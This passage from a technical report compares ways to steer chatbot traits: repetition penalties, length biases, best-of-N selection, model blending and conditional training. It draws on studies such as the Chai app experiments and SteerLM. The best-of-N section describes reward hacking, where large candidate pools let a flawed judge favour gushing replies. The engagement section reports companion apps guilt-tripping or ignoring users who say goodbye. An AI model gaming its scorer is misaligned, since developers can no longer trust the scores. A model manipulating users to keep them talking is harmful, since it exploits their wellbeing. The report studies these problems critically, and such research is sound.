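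Chen and Wang point out another flaw in the repetition penalty, which is that its strength depends on where the model happens to put the zero of its logits. Adding 5 to all three logits in the example leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but the same penalty of 1.3 then lowers "minutes" to 0.46 instead of 0.73. A value that suits one model may therefore be too strong for another. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on one small model a penalty of 1.3 turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The effect of a penalty also depends on the tokenizer. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that presence and frequency penalties had no effect on loops in a model that writes one byte at a time, because every common byte appears within a few steps and the penalties then lower them all together.

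N-gram blocking forbids any sequence of n tokens from occurring twice. With n = 4, a reply that has used a four-token product name cannot use it again. A newer method, DRY (Don't Repeat Yourself), instead penalises a token only if it would extend a copied passage, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on three small models with three seeds and equal tuning budgets. They measured the share of new tokens that extended a copy of at least four tokens, and separately tested a larger model, Llama-3-70B, on school maths.

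| Method | Steps that extend a copy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 92.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | not reported |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | not reported |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 88.4% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 92.0% |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 81.2% |

N-gram blocking removed the most repetition but lowered accuracy by 11 points. DRY seems to have little effect on accuracy in this table, but Weidmann devised it, and Chen and Wang found that it lowered scores by 2.5 to 14.2 points on two maths tests with smaller models. DRY also missed some loops in structured text because it stops matching at line breaks, colons and quotation marks.

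All these methods affect only literal repetition. They don't stop an assistant from giving the same advice three times in different words. They are also poorly suited to making a simulated user more repetitive. A negative frequency penalty would raise a word's logit each time the user said it, which would tend to produce a loop rather than a person who sometimes repeats a request.

### Length caps and the end-of-text token

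The simplest control on length is a cap, which stops the program after a set number of tokens even if the sentence is incomplete. The program can also impose a minimum by giving the end-of-text token a probability of zero until the reply is long enough. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) describes combining the two by blocking the end-of-text token and then cutting the text at the requested length.

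A gentler method adds a constant b to the end-of-text token's logit at every step, which multiplies the odds of stopping by *e* to the power b. In the earlier example of replies that average 50 tokens, the stop probability is 0.02, so the odds of stopping are 1 to 49. Setting b to −0.69 halves the odds to 1 to 98, a probability of 1/99, so the average rises to 99 tokens.

In a real reply, the stop probability is close to zero in mid-sentence and may be very high once the answer is complete. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that the same bias changes a token's probability by different amounts depending on the text before it. If the stop probability after a complete answer is 0.98, halving the odds of stopping lowers it only to 0.96. A bias of −5 lowers it to 0.25, so most replies continue past their natural end.

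But lowering the bias on the end-of-text token only shifts probability from that token to the others, in proportion to what they already had. If the model has already answered the question, those tokens tend to begin a restatement, an offer of further help or a digression. Under greedy decoding, the bias changes only where the text ends. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) shows, for image captions, that raising the bias produces the same caption cut off earlier. Lowering it therefore produces the original caption with more text at the end.

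Roush and colleagues tested an extreme case by disabling the end-of-text token and making ten models write 16,000 tokens. At temperature 1, a judge model's ratings fell from about 5 out of 10 at the start to 2.5 at the end, and 95 to 100 percent of the texts ended in a loop under top-p, min-p and three similar samplers. When the models could stop and were asked to continue each time they did, the final ratings were higher, at 3.8 to 4.5, and the loop rate under top-p fell to 50 percent. Few chatbots write at such length, so these figures overstate the risk of decline and loops in ordinary replies.

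Learned control already has an advantage in controlling length. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a trained component that scores candidate tokens by their effect on length. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the average deviation from an exact requested length from 71 to 44 percent, which is still a large error. It also gave more correct answers than a hard cap at the same average length.

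### Cooperativeness and engagement

Lowering the temperature can make a simulated user more or less cooperative, because it strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose the first token of an utterance determines whether it is on task, and the on-task option has a probability of 0.9. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 9 to 81, and raises the probability to 0.99. If the probability starts at 0.4, the same setting lowers it to 0.31. Changing the temperature also affects wording and repetition.

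A bias on particular words does no better, because cooperative and uncooperative remarks share most of their vocabulary. If a developer lowered the logit of "stop" to make a simulated user stay longer, the user could still leave by saying "I'm done", and would have trouble asking when to stop stirring. To catch every way of leaving without affecting other uses of the same words, the program would need some representation of what the utterance means, which a classifier or an adapter learns from examples.

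Engagement also spans several turns, but a sampling setting acts on one token at a time. Its formula has no term for how many turns have passed or how well the last answer worked. The link between sampling settings and engagement is even weaker for an assistant, because the user decides when to leave, and a longer reply might hold their interest or drive them away.

### A fair plain-sampling baseline

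A claim that learned control beats plain sampling is convincing only if the sampling settings were tuned as much as the learned method. In one part of the min-p evaluation, Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had about twice as many settings to choose from as top-p and ten times as many as temperature alone. Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even if all the settings are equally good. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten settings will look about 3 points better than a single one. Researchers should therefore choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. For verbosity, the baseline should include a tuned end-of-text bias as well as temperature.

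The two sets of replies should also have the same average length, unless length is the trait under test. If one assistant's replies are twice as long as another's, it may ask a question in 40 percent of them, compared with the other's 20 percent, without asking more often per sentence. Matching lengths takes little compute under greedy decoding, because one long run can be cut to produce every shorter version.

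Because sampling is random, each setting needs several seeds, and the uncertainty estimate should reflect the number of prompts as well as the number of runs. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) adds that researchers usually cannot know in advance how much two samplers could differ, so they cannot tell how large a study they need. The software should also stay fixed, because some programs apply temperature before truncation and others apply it after. Roush and colleagues found that min-p kept its quality up to temperature 3 when temperature was applied after truncation, but collapsed when it was applied before.

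Commercial interfaces limit which sampling settings a baseline can include. When La Rosa checked in July 2026, the documentation for OpenAI's chat-completions interface and Anthropic's messages interface still listed a temperature setting, with a default of 1.0. *AIDABench* (2026), a data-analysis test, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts either temperature or top-p but not both, and that some services ignore sampling settings when a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's interfaces have also offered frequency and presence penalties, while min-p and DRY are mainly found in open-source software. Support varies by model and mode, so a researcher should confirm that a setting has an effect before counting it as part of the baseline.

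## What is gained by choosing or switching between sampled replies?

Sampling settings act on one token at a time, but people react to whole replies. A developer can instead let the model finish several replies and send the best one, or let several models take turns replying.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-N sampling, the program generates N complete replies to the same message, scores each one, and shows the user only the highest-scoring reply. The scorer is usually a reward model, though a word counter is enough for verbosity.

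Suppose one in five of an assistant's replies is engaging and the judge always recognises them. Best-of-N then fails only if all N replies are dull, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 59 percent for N = 4 and 97 percent for N = 16. If only one reply in a hundred is engaging, N = 16 succeeds just 15 percent of the time. Best-of-N therefore works well only when the model already writes engaging replies fairly often. At a temperature of zero, all N replies are identical, so choosing between them gains nothing.

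Returns diminish as N grows. If replies average 60 words with a standard deviation of 15 and follow a bell curve, the shortest of 4 averages about 45 words, the shortest of 16 about 34, and the shortest of 64 about 25. Each step takes four times as much computing as the one before and removes fewer words. For a neutral level, the program can keep the reply closest to 60 words, which narrows the spread without moving the average. Whatever the target, the user has to wait while the program writes and scores all the replies, so the chatbot can't show its answer word by word.

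### How far the replies drift

Selection makes some replies more likely than they were under the base model. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply that best-of-N might send, take the logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-N makes it, then average over the replies sent. The standard bound, with natural logarithms, is

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N,

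which gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Drift therefore grows slowly, and no reply ever becomes more than N times as likely as before. A garbled reply with a probability of one in a million rises to at most 16 in a million at N = 16.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many researchers had treated as the exact drift, is only an upper bound. In the example with one engaging reply in five, the true drift is 0.36 at N = 4 and 1.44 at N = 16, and it cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61. The bound is close to the true drift when the judge's scores rarely tie and no single reply is likely, as with long conversational replies, but it is loose for questions with one obvious short answer.

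Beirami and colleagues also analysed a variant suited to intensity levels, in which the program draws replies until one passes a threshold, such as having fewer than 20 words. If one reply in five passes, this takes five draws on average, though about 3 percent of messages need more than 16. They found that this method improves replies more than best-of-N for the same amount of computing, but less for the same amount of drift.

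Low drift suggests that the model has kept most of its other abilities, but whether the selected replies are better depends on the judge.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose one reply in a hundred is a gushing compliment that users dislike but the judge scores above all other replies. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the N replies include an engaging one and none of these compliments.

| N | Success with a perfect judge | Success with the flawed judge |
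|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 57% |
| 16 | 97% | 83% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 53% |
| 512 | nearly 100% | 1% |

The judge's rare scoring errors hardly matter when it selects from 4 replies but ruin the method when it selects from 512, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a reply that it scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, the point beyond which stronger selection changes the output without improving its true quality.

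Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed this rise and fall on school maths problems. With a small Llama model, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical replies. Its predictions are poor on unusual replies, so they subtracted its error from each reply's score, which raised accuracy at N = 512 to 81.1 percent. Choosing the reply with the smallest error, without using the reward model's score, reached 80.3 percent, so most of the gain came from avoiding unusual replies. Avoiding them could backfire when steering a conversational trait, because a very terse reply from a talkative model is also unusual.

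### A judge for personal style

A judge can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested whether best-of-N can match a particular person's writing. Its nine datasets covered headlines, paper titles, tweets, long answers and product recommendations, and included the texts that each person had actually written. A 7-billion-parameter model was given some of the person's history and wrote 64 candidates per prompt.

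The researchers first used the person's own text as an answer key, picking the candidate whose wording overlapped most with it. The match kept improving as the number of candidates rose to N = 64. They then used four general-purpose reward models to pick the reply instead. The best of these captured at most 23 percent of the possible gain, and less than 12 percent on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers, it never did better than taking a single reply. General reward models learn to prefer replies that most people would like, which is little help when all the candidates are fluent and differ mainly in voice.

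Ma and colleagues then trained a small network of about 3 million parameters to predict the overlap from the writing model's activations. It beat all four reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on every dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model did slightly better after the researchers fine-tuned it on the same candidates. Every model chose from the same candidates, so the difference came entirely from what each model had learned.

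The researchers conclude that the model already generates well-matched replies, which only need to be selected. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the best score would rise by chance as more replies are sampled. A second overlap measure ranked the same reply first in only 12 to 37 percent of pools. The small network also did best on that second measure, which it had not trained on, so it had learned more than how to score well on the first. But no human readers checked whether its choices sounded like the person.

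### Learning from users of the Chai app

The best-known use of best-of-N for conversation comes from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is now far out of date, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. At each turn the model generated four replies, and a reward model built from the older, smaller GPT-2 chose one.

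The researchers trained the reward model on users' behaviour instead of paid raters' judgments. The simplest scheme counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message after it. Another counted a reply as good unless the user regenerated it. They tested each reward model in an A/B experiment, in which one random group of users talked to the chatbot with selection and another without it. They compared the groups, usually over twelve hours, on mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session. For the most promising reward models, they also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days and measured retention, the share still using the app on a given day.

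A reward model with 124 million parameters, trained on 125,000 replies, lengthened the mean conversation by 8.8 percent. With 24 million training replies, the gain was about 50 percent. About 14 percentage points of this gain came from giving the reward model more of the conversation as input. Apart from that, ten times as much training data added about 11 points, while making the reward model ten times larger added only 5.

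Raising N from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by another 13.6 percent. But an artificial one-second delay shortened them by 3 percent, and larger pools require more computation, so the researchers kept N at 4. Their abstract reports a gain of up to 70 percent, which is not among the measured results. That figure may combine the 50 percent gain with the extra gain from N = 16, since 1.51 × 1.136 is about 1.71.

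The abstract also links this 70 percent to a rise of more than 30 percent in retention, but the system with the best retention had lengthened conversations by only 17 percent. In that thirty-day test, the researchers compared three reward models with no selection at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
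| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model with the largest gain in conversation length had the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures are relative, so a 30 percent rise from a baseline of 10 percent would mean that 13 percent of users stayed.

Because both groups used the same chatbot, the experiment is good evidence that a learned judge can change users' behaviour. It is weaker evidence about conversational traits, because Irvine and colleagues did not report whether the chosen replies were longer, warmer or more likely to end in a question. A developer therefore can't tell which change in manner kept people talking. The paper also has an X in place of some numbers.

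### Switching models at random

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment on the same app that switched between models within a conversation. For each reply, the program picked one of three chatbots at random, with equal probability. Two had 6 billion parameters and one had 13 billion. Each chatbot received the whole conversation so far, including the others' replies, and the user saw a single character.

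The researchers gave separate groups of new users the blend, one of its three component models, or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they describe as having 175 billion parameters. They followed the groups for thirty days and measured retention and engagement, meaning the share of a group that was active at a given time. The blend beat each of its components and GPT-3.5 on both measures at day 20. Because only one small model ran per turn, each reply took about a twentieth of the computation GPT-3.5 needed, though all three models had to stay in memory.

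The size of the gain is unclear. According to the paper's formula and summary table, the logarithm of the blend's engagement relative to the weakest 6-billion-parameter model is 1.7 + 2.1 log t on day t. That would make the blend about 3,000 times as engaging at day 20, so the table must use an unstated scale. The group sizes are 5,000 users in a figure caption but at least 10,000 in the text. Some of the researchers worked for Chai Research, which runs the app. The comparison with GPT-3.5 was uneven, because the three small models had conversational fine-tuning and best-of-N selection, and the paper describes neither for GPT-3.5.

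The blend scored above all of its component models, although it might be expected to score near their average. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models learn from one another's replies during the conversation. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) offers some support for this. Models that took over a dialogue after five turns adapted to the earlier style, in a way that depended on which speaker they were replacing. But users may instead have enjoyed the variety, which copying would reduce by making the three models sound alike. Lu and colleagues could have separated these explanations by comparing each model's traits in blended conversations with its traits in conversations where it wrote every reply.

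They also did not measure whether the character stayed consistent. A companion that is tender in one reply and curt in the next may hold a user's attention for the wrong reason. Random switching also gives only coarse control over a trait. If three models average 20, 40 and 90 words per reply, an equal blend averages 50, but few of its replies may be near that length. Random switching is therefore a useful baseline for methods that try to hold a fixed profile.

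### Is time spent a good target?

Both Chai papers assume that people who enjoy a conversation stay longer and come back. This is plausible, and an app can record both measures without a survey. *SAGE* (2026) makes a similar case for Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose developers choose prompts by how many users return the next day. The developers reject any prompt that does worse on tests of safety or flattery. Ash's heavier users also show more improvement on a standard depression questionnaire. But this is only a correlation, and people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app.

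Engagement signals are also easy for a model to exploit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained a social chatbot through fifteen versions to increase engagement. Seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased it, with use per active user rising by up to 19.4 percent. For the other version, the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent, but use per active user fell by 2.9 percent and the chatbot overused emojis. Nie and colleagues also found that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and often gave one at the end of a chat. A model trained on those reactions would favour long answers and flattering goodbyes, so the researchers used such signals only to help choose training examples.

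Different signals can push a trait in opposite directions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. The most aggressive version earned 28 percent more of them but began to end conversations unnecessarily. Choosing replies with a judge that predicts whether the user will respond would instead favor replies that keep the conversation going.

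That incentive is troubling when the user wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model play the user of six companion apps, say goodbye after a short chat, and record the app's answer. They collected 1,200 answers and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, such as ignoring the goodbye or implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), five of the six apps used such tactics, which significantly increased engagement. A best-of-N system could select such replies without anyone intending it. If the user answers a guilt trip with "sorry, I really have to go", the guilt trip counts as engaging under the simplest Chai label.

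Evidence on how chatbots affect users' lives is mixed. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged reported slightly lower well-being, and most of the difference was associated with spending less time with other people in person. The second survey measured engagement, social contact and well-being at the same time, so loneliness may have led to the chatbot use rather than resulted from it.

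Randomised experiments avoid that problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for one day or two weeks. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction, even though most participants had used AI for practical tasks rather than company. By contrast, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 21-day trial in which people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games. Four weeks later, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

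Neither experiment measured the harm from tuning itself, because neither compared a chatbot tuned for engagement with an untuned version. But the farewell tactics alone are reason enough not to maximise time spent without other checks. A developer who uses best-of-N can at least switch off the engagement judge once the user says goodbye, and leave goodbyes out of the judge's training data. The Chai retention results suggest that this need not hurt the business much, since the judge that prolonged conversations the most improved retention the least.

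## Is it better to reweight words or to train in a control setting?

Best-of-N works only if the model already writes suitable replies fairly often. To get a trait that the model rarely shows, a developer has to change how the model writes. In weighted decoding, the program raises or lowers the scores of individual words as the model writes. In conditional training, the developer labels training examples with a control setting, and the model learns what kind of reply goes with each setting. Conditional training changes the model's weights once, and the developer can then pick a different setting for each conversation.

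See and colleagues made an early direct comparison of the two methods in 2019, using a chatbot for small talk. They trained it on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then on about 9,000 conversations between crowdworkers who played people with short invented biographies. The chatbot was a small recurrent network, a much older design than today's chatbots use, and it generated replies with beam search. Its scores are outdated, but the comparison still helps explain which traits suit which method.

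### The two formulas

In weighted decoding, each candidate word w gets the score

score(w) = log P(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(w),

where x is the conversation so far and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the words already written in the reply. Each fᵢ is a feature of the word, and its weight λᵢ is the control strength. For specificity, the feature is rarity. See and colleagues computed log(R/c) for every word, where R is the number of replies in the data and c is the number that contain the word. They then rescaled the results so that the commonest word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1.

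Suppose the chatbot has written "That sounds like a" and the next word could be "lot" (probability 0.3, rarity 0.1), "rewarding" (probability 0.1, rarity 0.5) or a stray foreign word (probability 0.001, rarity 1). Their scores are as follows.

| Weight on rarity | "lot" | "rewarding" | Stray word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −6.91 |
| 4 | −0.80 | −0.30 | −2.91 |
| 10 | −0.20 | 2.70 | 3.09 |

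The reply becomes more specific at a weight of 4 but turns into nonsense at 10. The safe range of weights also depends on the context. If "rewarding" had started with a probability of 0.01, the stray word would have overtaken "lot" at a weight of about 6.3, before "rewarding" could become the most likely word, so no weight would have produced it.

In conditional training, the model learns P(y | x, z), the probability of a reply y given the conversation x and a control setting z. Training minimises

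loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of words in the real reply. The loss falls when the model gives those words a higher probability, so the model benefits from learning which words tend to go with which setting. For specificity, See and colleagues averaged the rarity of the words in each training reply, sorted the replies into ten equal groups, and used the group number as z.

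For question-asking, z runs from 0 to 10, and a setting of 7 means that 70 percent of replies should include a question. See and colleagues assembled the training group for that setting so that 70 percent of its replies contained a question mark. The setting stays the same for a whole conversation, so the model has to decide when a question fits. They found that it was generally good at this, so they did not need a separate program to time the questions.

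### How each method fails

In practice, strong weights could make replies incoherent. When a user mentioned studying law, the chatbot without specificity control replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A weight of 3 added a sensible question about how long the user had been studying. A weight of 7 gave "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and a weight of 10 gave a string of fragments in several languages.

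Conditional training kept its replies to the law student appropriate at every setting shown, but it changed specificity less than weighted decoding did. Across the configurations that people later judged, average rarity ranged from 0.15 to 0.25 with conditional training and from 0.11 to 0.40 with weighted decoding. The human replies in the data averaged 0.21, so both methods could match human specificity, and much of weighted decoding's extra range was not useful.

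Word weights control question-asking poorly because asking a question is a property of the whole sentence, not of any one word. See and colleagues tried weighting a list of question words and the question mark. A positive weight could produce "What???????", and a negative weight discouraged statements that merely contained a question word, such as "I'm learning how to knit". Conditional training produced question rates from 1.4 to 97.7 percent.

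That range shrank when the researchers combined the question setting with a penalty on repetition. At the top setting, the question rate fell to 79.7 percent, because the penalty discouraged pairs of words that the chatbot had used in earlier turns, and many questions need "do you" or "what is". Applying the penalty only when ranking finished candidates brought the rate back to 99.5 percent, but repeated word pairs rose from 1.3 to 7.6 percent. With the ordinary penalty, calibration was quite good except at the top setting. Requests for 0, 10, 40, 70 and 100 percent gave 2, 17, 49, 66 and 80 percent, an average error of 8.6 points.

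But conditional training failed completely to control repetition, because the training conversations contained too few repetitive replies for the model to learn from. The model also learned only a weak link between the control setting and how closely a reply related to the partner's last message. See and colleagues concluded that the model could learn simple properties of a reply, such as whether it contains a question mark, but not how the reply relates to the message before it.

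Weighted decoding could control relatedness by favouring words close in meaning to the partner's message. When asked whether it often went for coffee, the chatbot answered "I do, usually at starbucks" at a weight of 5, but listed drinks at a weight of 11.

### What people preferred

See and colleagues then had crowdworkers test 28 configurations of the chatbot. More than 100 people chatted with each one for six turns and then rated it on eight qualities: engagingness, interestingness, inquisitiveness, listening, avoiding repetition, fluency, making sense and humanness. Most scales ran from 1 to 4. The scores below are adjusted for differences between raters and have standard deviations of roughly 0.1.

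| Speaker | Engagingness | Making sense | Replies with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no trait control | 2.29 | 3.35 | 80.9% |
| Repetition penalties only | 2.82 | 3.58 | 50.0% |
| Penalties + trained question setting of 7 | 2.99 | 3.47 | 65.7% |
| Penalties + specificity weight of 4 | 2.96 | 3.54 | 45.5% |
| Penalties + trained specificity setting of 7 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 16.5% |
| Stricter repetition penalties only | 2.97 | 3.70 | 44.6% |
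| Human | 3.04 | 3.68 | 28.8% |

Repetition penalties account for 0.53 of the 0.70-point gap between the uncontrolled chatbot and the most engaging one. Without them, nearly half of the chatbot's word pairs repeated one from its earlier turns, compared with under 5 percent for people. The most engaging chatbot matched the raw score of a 2018 chatbot competition's winner, which had learned from about twelve times as much text. The most engaging chatbot still scored a full point below humans on humanness.

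That chatbot asked a question in 65.7 percent of its replies, more than twice the human rate. The evidence for this particular rate is weak, because engagingness changed little across almost the entire range. A chatbot that asked in 2 percent of replies scored 2.84, and one that asked in 99.5 percent scored 2.74. The chatbot rated the best listener asked in 48.9 percent. The task also told people to get to know each other, and someone who just wanted instructions would probably tolerate fewer questions.

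The decoding method changed the question rate as much as most of the trained settings did. With no trait control, the chatbot asked questions in 6.5 percent of its replies under greedy decoding and 80.9 percent under beam search. Neither version was engaging, and both repeated themselves constantly. A researcher who changed the decoding method while adding a question setting could have mistaken the effect of decoding for an effect of the setting.

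For specificity, See and colleagues also had crowdworkers read two conversations and pick the more interesting speaker. Each controlled chatbot was compared with the one that had only repetition penalties, roughly 300 times. Crowdworkers picked the chatbot with weighted decoding in 84.1 percent of comparisons at a weight of 6 and 75.5 percent at a weight of 4. They picked the one with conditional training, at a setting of 7, in 56.2 percent.

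The weight of 4 and the trained setting of 7 produced almost the same average rarity, 0.212 and 0.216, so rarer words can't explain the gap between them. Questions might explain it, since the trained setting cut the question rate from 50.0 to 16.5 percent, while the weight left it at 45.5 percent. Specific replies in the training data were probably more often statements than questions, and a model trained on such data learns both habits together. Weighting single words doesn't transfer that association as directly. The weight of 6 lowered the score for making sense from 3.58 to 3.41 and the fluency score from 3.53 to 3.34.

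### Is learned control safer?

See and colleagues concluded that training a model to satisfy the control setting is safer than altering its decoding. Their specificity results support this at the extremes, where the worst score for making sense was 3.46 with conditional training and 2.87 with weighted decoding. A badly chosen weight may produce gibberish rather than the slightly dull replies that result from a badly chosen trained setting.

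The study's largest improvement came from weighted decoding. Late in the project, the researchers also found that stricter penalties, which blocked word pairs repeated within a reply or copied from the partner, raised engagingness to 2.97 with no learned control. The best chatbot with a trained question setting scored practically the same, 2.99, with the weaker penalties. The study therefore doesn't show that learned control added anything to engagingness beyond what better-chosen word weights could achieve.

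The better method depends on the trait, so it is not always the safer one. Weighted decoding suits repetition because a program can detect a repeated word pair exactly, and this chatbot repeated itself so much that discouraging repetition nearly always helped. The training data also had too few bad examples to teach the model what to avoid. Conditional training suits question-asking, a property of the whole reply that depends on timing, which the model could learn from thousands of ordinary conversations. The most engaging chatbot combined the two methods in this way, and a developer today has good reason to do the same. Conditional training needs labelled examples and a training run, whereas weighted decoding needs neither but slows down the chatbot's replies.

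Some later methods reweight words without a hand-made list. Zhang and colleagues' sliders use the same formula, but the feature is the change in a word's log-probability when a phrase such as "formal" is added to the prompt. The model recomputes this change at every step, so a word such as "how" can become more likely in one sentence and less likely in another. In a test, twelve participants met an average of 3.61 out of 4 target preferences with widgets and 3.31 when they could only rewrite prompts. Only about half of the widgets were sliders, and some of the others replaced words in the prompt, so the improvement cannot be attributed to reweighting alone.

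Steering at decoding time can still break sentences in current models. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a way to shorten the replies of three current open models without training. An early version cut length substantially but often stopped mid-sentence, so the finished method also restricts where a reply may end. Making a model more likely to stop, like putting a weight on question words, changes a single decision and does not itself account for whether the sentence is complete.

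### Control settings in large models

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) brought conditional training to large assistant models with *SteerLM*, a method from Nvidia. They fine-tuned models of 13 and 43 billion parameters on replies labelled for seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity. Each label is a number from 0 to 9, written into the model's input as text such as "humor:9". The training loss has the same form as the one See and colleagues used.

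The main addition is a second model that predicts the labels. It learns from replies that people have rated, then labels other collections of conversations, so the developer doesn't have to pay people to rate everything. This eases a shortage of labels, but the data still needs enough examples of each trait. If hardly any replies are repetitive, labelling more replies won't teach the assistant much about repetition.

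Higher settings made the replies more toxic, as intended, but unevenly. Dong and colleagues gave the larger model 100 provocative prompts and scored its replies with a toxicity classifier that runs from 0 to 1. Settings of 0, 3, 6 and 9 gave average scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. The full range moved the average by only 0.04, and more than half of that came from the step from 0 to 3.

Humour changed more abruptly. When asked for a joke, the assistant said it didn't know any at settings up to 6 and told one at 9. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings, but at 9 it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!" This reply is funnier but suggests no activities, so the setting changed content as well as manner.

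*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) added a setting for verbosity, which the original method lacked. About 200 annotators helped rate some 37,000 replies from 0 to 4 for verbosity, complexity, coherence, correctness and helpfulness. They judged verbosity relative to the request, so two replies of equal length could get different ratings. For a yes-or-no question, "Yes" is succinct and a full explanation is verbose. But a top rating covered both rich detail and rambling repetition, so the setting does not separate the two.

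Turning up verbosity on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model raised the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1. That measure is based on word and sentence length, so it may have missed part of the change. For example, the assistant explained gravity as a pulling force at low complexity and as curved spacetime at high complexity. Wang and colleagues report average length only for the lowest and highest verbosity settings, so their results don't show whether length rose evenly between them.

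Commercial models now offer a similar control. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) announced a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels, which any explicit instruction about length overrides. OpenAI does not explain how the setting works, so we don't know whether it relies on conditional training. In the announcement's sample answers about why the sky is blue, the low and medium versions each have roughly 90 words and the high version has about 270, though this is only one question. OpenAI says in its help pages that the setting influences detail without imposing a hard limit, and tells developers who need a minimum length to ask for it in the prompt.

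Training in a control setting is not always safe at this scale either. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted away from its starting model and reached a very large perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' original version had a perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.2 for a model fine-tuned without the labels. The two versions differed in training data and procedure, which suggests that the safety of learned control depends on how the training is done.

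### Training towards the requested level

Ordinary conditional training rewards the model for imitating labelled replies, not for hitting the level that a developer requests. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original SteerLM does nothing explicit to make replies match their requested attributes. A revised version, SteerLM 2.0, derives a target from Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x),

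where a is the set of requested attribute values. A reply should be likely if the model would write it anyway and if the attribute predictor gives it the requested values. This has the same form as the general target p(y) · c(y) from the start of the report. SteerLM 2.0 samples several replies during training and moves the model's probabilities towards the target, so the assistant doesn't have to search through samples each time it answers a user.

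Reward-based training can also target several goals at once. *Conditioned Language Policy* describes fine-tuning a single model so that a developer can choose at decoding time how to trade off conflicting goals, such as creativity and safety.

The clearest measurements of calibration come from Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite texts to be, for example, "slightly more formal" or "much harder to read". They then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites close to the requested levels of formality and reading difficulty. The setting is given in words instead of a numerical label, but the model learns what each setting should produce, as in conditional training.

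The researchers separated two kinds of error. Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot along the requested trait, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are the unrequested change in other traits, divided by the total change. Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, with formality unchanged. If difficulty rises by 0.3 and formality by 0.1, the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the side effects are 0.1/√(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32.

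| Method | Miscalibration | Side effects | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Best of 128 rewrites | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

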